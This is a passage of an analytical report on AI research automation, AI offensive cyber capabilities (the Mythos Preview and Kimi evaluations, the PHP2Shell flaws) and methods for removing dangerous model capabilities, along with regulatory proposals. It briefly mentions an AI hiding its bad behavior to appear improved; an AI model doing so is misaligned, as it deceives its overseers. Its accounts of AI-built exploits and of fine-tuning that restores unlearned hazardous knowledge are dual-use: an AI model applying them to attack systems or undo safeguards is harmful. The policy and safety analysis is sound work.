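
Testing whether proof training speeds up AI research requires a measure of AI research ability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into coming up with and prioritizing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, which belongs mainly to the second stage.

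They propose more than a dozen measures to fill the gaps. Some test ability, for instance by comparing people and AI systems on the same task in randomized trials. Others record what happens in practice, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Companies could also report the number of researchers they employ and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Since no single measure tracks automation perfectly, they suggest combining several.

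Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three measures the company has begun publishing: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI's actions and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives details of the first measure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to complete autonomy.

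By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the AI does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

The rise is too large to ignore, but one Claude model was grading the work of other Claude models, and the share of work Claude does doesn't directly measure how much faster projects finish. If the tasks were done one after another, Claude did its 26% instantly, and everything else took as long as before, projects would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if people spend the time they save waiting for experiments.

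The overlap with proving varies widely between tasks. The table uses the four stages that Chan and colleagues describe and lists the engineering work separately. The last two columns are a rough judgment.

| Task in AI research | How one can check the result | Similarity to proving |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and repairing code | Compilers and tests, within minutes | High |
| Making code run faster | Same output in less time | High |
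| Choosing ideas | Experiments, often after days or weeks | Low |
| Designing experiments | Partly by checking code, partly by expert judgment | Medium |
| Monitoring large training runs | Signs of failure, often ambiguous | Low |
| Analyzing results | Checking calculations and repeating experiments | Medium |

Automation could make the low-similarity tasks more important. If AI writes code almost instantly, a research team will spend more of its time deciding what to test and waiting for results, and further improvements in coding will save less time. AI may eventually do well at the other tasks too. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. Training on proofs is unlikely to teach that skill, because judging a research idea involves uncertainty that checking a proof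 does not.

AI research ability can also help verification more than it helps most safety work. Chan and colleagues worry that automation will speed up capabilities research more than safety research because safety is harder to measure. For example, a system might appear to improve by hiding its bad behavior. Verification largely avoids this difficulty once people have agreed on the specification, because a checker can verify each result. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track separately how quickly AI is automating capabilities and safety research. Verification should also be reported separately from other safety research, since combining them could hide slow progress on the rest.

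None of these measures can isolate the effect of training on proofs. Claude's share of research rose in the same year that it proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, but Anthropic also improved its models in many other ways. The results that Ji and colleagues and Kim and Yun report for their provers do not isolate it either, because MiniF2F scores do not measure ability at AI research. A controlled comparison would need to score the stages of research separately. If proof training mainly teaches skills that programming also uses, its effect should be largest in repairing and speeding up code, and small or absent in choosing experiments. An equally large gain in choosing experiments would suggest that proof training improves reasoning more generally, which would make the spillover much more worrying.

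## Does AI for computer security help defenders more than attackers?

Attackers gain little from a proof that a program is safe, but both sides can use a newly discovered security flaw. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such flaws. In the long run this will probably help defenders more, at least where software has active maintainers and its users install fixes promptly. Elsewhere attackers may gain more, because AI has sped up finding and exploiting flaws much more than it has sped up getting fixes installed.

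### What could Claude Mythos Preview do?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at computer security that the company withheld it from the public and gave access only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

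Each exercise tests one skill, while a real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from the first look around to full control. It estimates that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. With so few attempts, that improvement could be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that one before.

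The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it has access to the network. But the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might get further.

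*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own researchers searched real software for flaws with little human work. The model first rates each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then read the most promising files, guess what might be wrong and run the program to test the guess. A final copy checks whether each reported flaw is real and important.

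Within weeks, the researchers had found thousands of flaws that the model rated as serious. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Human experts reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

Besides a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to make a program do something its owner does not allow. Mythos Preview improved most at developing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability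 to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

### Did the security skills come from general training?

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements help the model both repair and exploit flaws.

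An AI researcher outside Anthropic, who had no inside information, speculated that the cause was instead reinforcement learning aimed directly at attacking and defending software. This method needs tasks with checkable results, and security has many of them. Open-source programs provide plenty of practice targets, and checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic's experience with Firefox supports the point about checking. The company had tools that detect memory errors automatically, and all 112 flaws it reported after a search with Opus 4.6 were real.

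The two accounts make different predictions. If the skills came from general training, security should have improved roughly as much as programming and other long tasks. Any company that builds an equally good programming agent should then get the security skills, whether it wants them or not. If the skills came from targeted training, security should have improved much more than other subjects. Rivals that built similar exercises could also catch up with smaller models, perhaps within a year.

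Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead is consistent with targeted training, but the review did not compare it with the model's gain in ordinary programming. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview also had the highest scores of any model on a variety of programming tests.

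Epoch AI also distinguishes the version released in April from an earlier one saved partway through development. The earlier version was about as good at security as GPT-5.5, and the April version was much better. Developers usually finish pretraining before they run such tests, so the difference probably came from post-training. That fits the outside researcher's emphasis on reinforcement learning, though the training may not have involved security exercises, since long programming tasks could also teach a model to keep going through the many steps of an exploit.

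The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had just offered defenders up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the curl library and raised four false alarms, but curl is heavily audited and earlier AI tools had already scanned it, so it may have had few flaws left to find. This uneven improvement slightly favors targeted training as the explanation, because a successful exploit gives reinforcement learning an especially clear signal.

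This evidence can't show which of the two accounts is right. Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, because its staff know what the training contained. But both accounts could be partly right, since a model can practice on security flaws during ordinary programming exercises without anyone "explicitly" training it to attack.

The general account poses a bigger problem for differential technological development. If it is right, every advance in programming also improves the ability to attack, even if the training leaves out security. A company that wants a better defender must also build a better programmer, and therefore a better AI engineer. If the ability came from targeted training instead, a company could at least choose whether to add the security exercises, though these would probably improve programming as well. Neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI measured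 the effect on AI research.

### How much does a head start help?

Project Glasswing began with twelve organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its security capabilities that security professionals can apply for.

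Giving defenders a head start is differential technological development on a scale of months. It gives them time to prepare, but it cannot make a capability defense-dominant, because that depends on what happens once both sides have it. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The value of the head start depends on how much defenders fix before then.

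When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, partly because the search had been running for only a few weeks and Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them on. But in June the company still described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, while the program included roughly 200 organizations.

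Fixing flaws can also help attackers. Once a fix is published, anyone can compare the old and new code to see roughly where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn such known flaws into exploits. Attackers with this ability can target any computer without the fix, and they do not have to be good at finding flaws because defenders have already found them.

### Why is fixing slower than finding?

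Defenders have the advantage that they usually have the source code and can scan a program before anyone else sees it. Fixing a flaw at that stage is easier because no customer has to install an update. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favor defenders eventually, and they cite fuzzing as a precedent. People worried that the first large-scale fuzzers would help attackers, and attackers did find flaws with them, but fuzzers are now standard tools for protecting open-source software.

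Most of the world's software is already in use, however. When someone reports a flaw in it, the maintainers have to confirm the report, write a fix that does not break anything else, test it and distribute it. Then everyone who runs the program has to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw on one unpatched computer, and usually loses little if an attempt fails.

A simple calculation shows how the balance can change as AI improves. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders use equally good models, each of which finds any given flaw with probability p. If their searches are independent and every computer gets each fix at once, the average number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

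100 × p × (1 − p).

If only a share s of computers have the fixes, the average number that attackers can use against a randomly chosen computer is

100 × p × (1 − s × p).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if all computers have the fixes | Usable flaws if 80% have them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

If flaws are fixed instantly, better models first increase the danger and then remove it. But if a fifth of computers are unpatched, attackers still have 20 usable flaws even when the models are perfect, more than twice as many as when the models were poor.

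A head start helps defenders during the dangerous middle period. If there are 100 flaws, defenders can find half of them, and all computers get the fixes, then attackers who can find only a tenth are left with 5 usable flaws, compared with 25 if they could also find half. This assumes the two sides find flaws independently, and the real numbers would also depend on how much their discoveries overlap. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, defenders will fix more of what attackers would have found.

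### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs much of the web, including sites built with WordPress. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the dates of events up to the fix, except for the first attempted attacks.

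| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the problem |
| July 30, 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit through an OpenAI program |
| August 11 | Calif reports a serious attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| October 17 | Amazon detects the first attempted attacks |
| October 20 | News of the flaws leaks |
| October 21 | The PHP project publishes the fixes |
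| October 26 | The US cybersecurity agency confirms that attackers have exploited the flaws |
| October 29 | The security firm GreyNoise has counted at least six successful attacks |

The audit produced a serious attack within 12 days, and the fix took another 71. The underlying problem was in parts of PHP that handle nearly every request, so any repair risked slowing PHP down or breaking other software. The security team had considered several repairs since 2024 but could not agree on one, and the work repeatedly stalled without a demonstrated attack. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The reports in August made the fix its security staff's top priority. Building an exploit, which is an attacker's skill, therefore helped the defense by showing the maintainers that a theoretical problem was real.

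Calif and OpenAI both reported the same cause on the same day, so attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too. Leaving the flaw unfixed would have been risky even if nobody had published it.

AI can also slow maintainers down by increasing the number of reports they have to check. After July 1, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and received over 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors, one of whom reads and tries to reproduce every report before the team decides on it. A model that builds exploits can reduce this work. Epoch AI notes that a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real, which seems to be one reason Mythos Preview raises relatively few false alarms.

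Even a finished fix does not reach servers directly. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) reports an interview with Dusch, a security engineer who worked on the release. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install versions packaged by other organizations, which had to prepare their own updates. The team gave these organizations the fix early on condition that they keep it secret until the release. One company published it more than six hours too soon. Dusch warned that people can now turn a fix into an exploit much faster than before, so early publication could give attackers a useful head start.

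InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators were still working out that day whether they ran PHP and where to get the update. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that many servers were running outdated versions. The team had helped prepare fixes for some versions that PHP no longer supported, and had worked with firewall companies so that they could block attacks on servers whose owners had not yet installed the fixes.

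### Why was there no wave of break-ins?

*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the bug, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones. A day later, experts interviewed in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) said that most of the published exploits worked only under ideal laboratory conditions.

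Some attacks succeeded. The security firm Dream says that a suspected Chinese group breached servers affiliated with the US government by combining the PHP exploit with another flaw (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). But the feared mass exploitation had apparently not happened by October 27 (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

*Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (Pavur, 2026) describes a public test of how hard the attack was. Pavur put the key to $500 worth of bitcoin on a vulnerable server and invited the public to steal it. He estimates that tens of thousands of people tried. Two ran the program that displayed the key, and only one of them read it, using an exploit he had tailored to that server. Pavur concludes that the flaw was a real danger outside the laboratory, but that relatively unskilled attackers with AI could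 not yet exploit flaws of this kind.

The experiment helps explain the lack of mass break-ins. If quick patching were the only reason, far more people should have broken into a server that its owner had deliberately left vulnerable. The experiment is less informative about the best attackers, who would be unlikely to reveal a valuable exploit for $500. A skilled group can also spend weeks on one important target, as the campaign that Dream describes would have required.

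The alarm led companies and governments to take hundreds of websites offline on the day of the fix, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, and some Japanese banks did the same. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Nobody knew on October 21 how hard the flaws would be to exploit, though the response may look excessive in hindsight. If AI keeps producing discoveries like this one, defenders will spend a lot of money and working time even on attacks that never succeed.

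### Breaking a system before anyone uses it

Defense would be much easier if AI found weaknesses in a system before anyone depended on it. For example, a model might find an attack on a proposed standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it.

If someone discovers an attack on a cryptographic scheme before anyone has deployed it, the designers can withdraw the scheme without having to update servers or protect messages. If the same attack is discovered ten years after the scheme became a standard, attackers might be able to forge software updates or identity documents while organizations spend years replacing the scheme.

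An ability to attack is almost purely protective when it is used on a design before people rely on it, but it could do great harm afterwards. Public competitions for new standards let everyone attack a design early, and AI could make those attacks much stronger. Defenders can do something similar with ordinary software by having AI attack each new version before they release it.

### Who gains more?

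Published assessments tend to be hopeful about the long run and worried about the near future. AISI says AI's security skills are dual use and could greatly improve defense, but it urges organizations to invest in defense now, starting with basics such as regular updates. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more eventually, though attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies release their models carelessly. They work for a company that sells such models, but their argument about fixing flaws before release does not depend on that. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

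The answer probably differs between kinds of software. A large company that scans its code before release and updates its own servers within hours should become harder to attack as models improve. A small business with an old version of PHP may become easier to attack, because each published fix gives attackers a clue to a flaw that the business never patches. Many industrial machines and household devices are in the same position, since their manufacturers rarely update them. An average across all software would hide this difference, and attackers can choose the weakest targets.

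Speeding up repairs would therefore help defenders more than finding more flaws, at least for software in which AI has already found more flaws than the maintainers can fix. Some remedies involve little or no AI. For example, the PHP Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked full-time on the October fix. Paying maintainers, supporting old versions for longer and installing updates automatically would all help defenders without making any model better at attacking software or doing AI research.

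## Can a dangerous capability be held back while a useful one advances?

Some protective projects, unlike faster patching, need a better model, and their developers can try to keep the dangerous capability out of it. Experiments on fairly small models suggest this works well for specialized knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. It seems to work much less well for skills that a model can build from general ability, such as breaking into software. AI research ability is more like hacking than virology, so it is hard to hold back by technical means, and a law against it would be hard to write.

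### Leaving material out of training

Data filtering means removing text on a subject before a model trains on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them without biology texts that might help someone make a biological weapon. To sort hundreds of millions of documents with little compute, a program first searched each one for words from a list, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, it deleted every document with at least two of these words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents meant for the final stage of training and kept those it judged harmless.

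The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of a dangerous-biology test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after pretraining.

The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The texts and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, which would deter an amateur but not a government.

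Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models then answered well, because they could still use the missing facts once they were supplied. An AI agent that can search the web could likewise find the missing facts, at least those that are public.

Deleting whole documents is wasteful if only one sentence is dangerous, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep the rest of biology. A model trained on unfiltered data could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was one-thirtieth.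 With token filtering, the largest model's scores on medical exam questions fell to around chance, with no noticeable loss in biology. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though today's best models are far larger.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, by far the most expensive stage to repeat. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by adjusting its weights. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that hazardous text produces a scrambled pattern of activity inside the network while other text produces the same pattern as before. The model then answers questions on the hazardous subject badly, but it still contains much of the knowledge.

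Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, measured how easily a removed capability returns. They tested a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons on which guessing would score 25%. The unlearning method RMU cut the model's score from 83.2% to 44.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, which was not intended to restore the knowledge, raised the score to 78.3%, recovering almost nine-tenths of the loss. A company that adapts such a model for customer service might undo the protection by accident.

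### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

A third method, localization, trains a model so that its knowledge of a subject collects in particular weights, which the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic and its fellowship program, tried this with biology. They trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology, under three rules:

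- When the model reads an article labeled as biology, training adjusts only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For all remaining articles, training adjusts every weight as usual.

The researchers then set the reserved weights to zero. The model was slightly worse at other subjects, as if it had received about 5% less training. Bringing its biology knowledge back to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as a strictly filtered model needed. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million.

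Localization tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize, even unlabeled biology text mostly changes those weights. The researchers measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but the network outside the reserved weights learned only as much from them as it would have from one million tokens in ordinary training.

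*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 5 billion weights with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. The results closely matched those of separate models trained on filtered data, which together took five times as much computation to train. However, the researchers tested how well the models predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether they could break into computer systems. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps substantially with a useful one.

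Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished models. Many large models contain "experts", small networks of which only a few process each token. The team added new experts, trained the hazardous knowledge into them while training the old ones on general text, and then deleted the new ones. After a light round of RMU to remove what hazardous knowledge remained, the model scored 32.4% on the biology test. The same ordinary fine-tuning that had undone RMU used on its own raised this score only to 42.8%. The model's general knowledge score changed by less than three points.

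Localizing a dangerous capability in a removable module works well against dual use, because a company can release the model without the module and give the full version to people it trusts. It does much less about spillover inside the company, because the developer would also have to remove the module from its own copy. Companies have little use for knowledge about biological weapons, but they badly want models that can do AI research.

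### Why did Kimi K3.1 Pro keep most of its hacking skill?

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to hold back one dangerous skill, exploiting software flaws, in a model close to the frontier. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it cannot control how people use them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's skill at exploiting flaws rose steadily with post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the data from a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public version, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

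Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. The released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore left about five-sixths of the gain over Kimi K3 (48 of 57 percentage points), though they doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

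One explanation is that developers can leave out facts but not skills that come from general reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues similarly attribute their own success to scientific facts being precise and appearing in only a small share of documents. Writing an exploit depends more on habits that almost any programming exercise teaches, such as testing a guess and trying again when it fails. Moonshot's test also supplied the program's source code and a short hint, so missing facts would have mattered less, as in the biology test where the models could read the relevant passage.

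A small gain in general reliability can make a model much better at exploiting software, because an exploit can fail at any of many steps. If an exploit takes 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will complete 36% of its exploits. At 99% per step it will complete 82%, and at 99.5%, 90%. This could explain why the exploit score more than doubled from K3 to K3.1 Pro, while the score on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks rose only from about 56 to 61.

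Still, Moonshot's experiment is a weak test of this explanation. K3.1 Pro starts from the same base as K3, and Moonshot removed security material only in the later stages of training, so the model kept whatever the base had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the beginning of training. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material. A better experiment would remove security material from every stage of training and then give the model long practice at ordinary programming. If the model could still write exploits, the skill would have to come from general training.

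It is also unclear how much useful capability, if any, was lost through the cuts. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The published accounts don't include a score for the version without the cuts, which might have done better.

Moonshot said it did not want its open release to push the limits of AI hacking. By its own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another model with public weights, solved 85.7% of the same exploit tasks. The cuts therefore moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of V4.1-Flash to behind it. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first model with public weights to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

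### Kimi K3 was strong in general and weak at exploits

The earlier Kimi K3 is evidence that capabilities can advance separately. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and the 32-step corporate network on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had been the best at hacking among models with public weights.

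| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws that gave full control | Average step reached in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it had the necessary skills but could not use them reliably. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from mistakes. It made progress on the hardest set of challenges but solved none.

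The Decoder contrasts these results with K3's strong scores on general benchmarks and suggests that distillation may explain the difference. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of code but very few exploits. A model trained on those answers could learn to program almost as well as Claude without learning to attack software.

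If this is right, leaving out examples of a skill can hold it back even while general ability rises, which the simple distinction between facts and skills rules out. But the distillation is only alleged, and its effect on K3's hacking skills is inferred from test scores. The evidence for the gap is also limited, because ExploitBench covers flaws in only one piece of software and the simulated network had no active defenders.

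K3 may simply have had too little training. K3.1 Pro received much more reinforcement learning, and its exploit score was 81%, up from K3's 33%, even though Moonshot had removed the security tasks. This suggests that K3 lacked general reliability at least as much as it lacked examples of attacks. The gap between general ability and hacking ability also closed quickly, in the three months between K3's release in July and K3.1 Pro's in October. That delay has some value if defenders use it to fix flaws, but it does not hold hacking ability back for long.

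### Would narrow models be safer?

A program that plays chess better than any human cannot write software or design a virus. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill hopes for similarly narrow systems that would help governments cope with rapid change. They would be far better than people at forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and finding agreements that benefit all sides. He calls this "artificial wisdom" and wants it to arrive before more general or more dangerous AI.

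Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn everything it needs by playing against itself. Forecasting an election or a war requires wide reading and an understanding of how people behave, and the result may not be known for months. To build a forecasting system, developers would probably have to start with a general model and train it further, which brings back the problem of transfer.

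Forecasting seems further from AI research than proving theorems does, because it involves little programming. But AI researchers forecast when they decide which experiment is worth a month of computing time. A model that learned to forecast very well might be good at choosing experiments, so even artificial wisdom could have some spillover.

### Can rules separate what training cannot?

Most plans for an international AI project would put all frontier training under its control. MacAskill objects that this would stop the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous. He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that both use more than a certain amount of computation and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce another potentially catastrophic technology, such as an engineered pathogen.

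He suggests two ways to do this. Companies might need permission for every training run above the limit, which they would get if they were trusted, accepted oversight and agreed not to meaningfully improve AI's research ability. Or they could train without permission, but would be breaking the law if the resulting system meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. He considers the first version more restrictive and the second riskier.

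Governments would also speed up the helpful capabilities. They could offer grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy systems that reach a certain standard, or have the international project build them. MacAskill expects companies to accept this more readily than a general ban. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race, because they would share many of the benefits. Some of these systems would be beneficial even if a rival had them. For example, two hostile countries are both better off if each has AI that is good at finding treaties both would accept.

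He argues that the limit could be enforced because only a handful of companies could afford training runs above it. Inspectors could test models at regular intervals during training or even work inside the companies. Cheating would be unattractive because whistleblowers might expose it, the penalties could include prison, and companies could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. He therefore thinks the rules could work without an exact list of forbidden capabilities, just as fraud is illegal although no law can describe every form of it.

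MacAskill admits that the rules might not cover every capability that turns out to be dangerous, and that other people might fine-tune a permitted model until it has a prohibited capability. The experiments on unlearning suggest that the second problem is serious. A company could remove a capability well enough to pass an inspection, and a customer could then restore most of it with ordinary fine-tuning. The limit on computation would not prevent this, because fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a frontier training run.

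A reader of the note also objected that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research. MacAskill's comparison with fraud partly addresses this. Courts regularly apply vague standards, and a company that trains a model on thousands of AI research projects could hardly claim to be building something else.

But AI research ability may well be a by-product of honest work on programming, whereas most fraud is not a by-product of honest business. A law based on a company's aims would allow a developer who sincerely wants a better programming assistant to build a better AI researcher, while a law based on results might prohibit the programming assistant too. Claude, a general product that Anthropic sells, already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. A strict rule would therefore cost companies far more than MacAskill's argument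 about profits assumes, and give them a stronger reason to cheat or to lobby against it.

Regulators could make the rule more precise by setting a maximum score on a set of AI research tasks and fine-tuning each model before testing it. Like a speed limit, the maximum could be somewhat arbitrary and still work. However, ordinary training in programming would keep pushing models toward the limit. Regulators would eventually have to either hold back useful programming ability too or allow the research ability.

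## What do earlier protective technologies show?

Work on missile shields, asteroid deflection, biodefense and safer drugs either advanced something dangerous or could have. The mechanisms differ, and few resemble the transfer that happens inside a neural network. Clean energy is a more encouraging case. Governments favored it over fossil fuels for decades, and it has become cheap enough to compete. That worked partly because solar panels can replace coal plants, whereas most protective AI does not replace dangerous AI.

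### Does a missile shield make a first strike more tempting?

In the 1980s, US President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield to protect the country from nuclear attack, under a program that became known as "Star Wars". Nielsen recounts that many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely. Each superpower held back from attacking because the other could retaliate, and a shield might take that ability away from one side.

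Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If it waits for its rival to attack, 900 warheads get through and the shield is almost worthless. If it attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the shield can stop the remaining 100. The rival can do the same calculation, so it has a reason to build more warheads or to fire early in a crisis.

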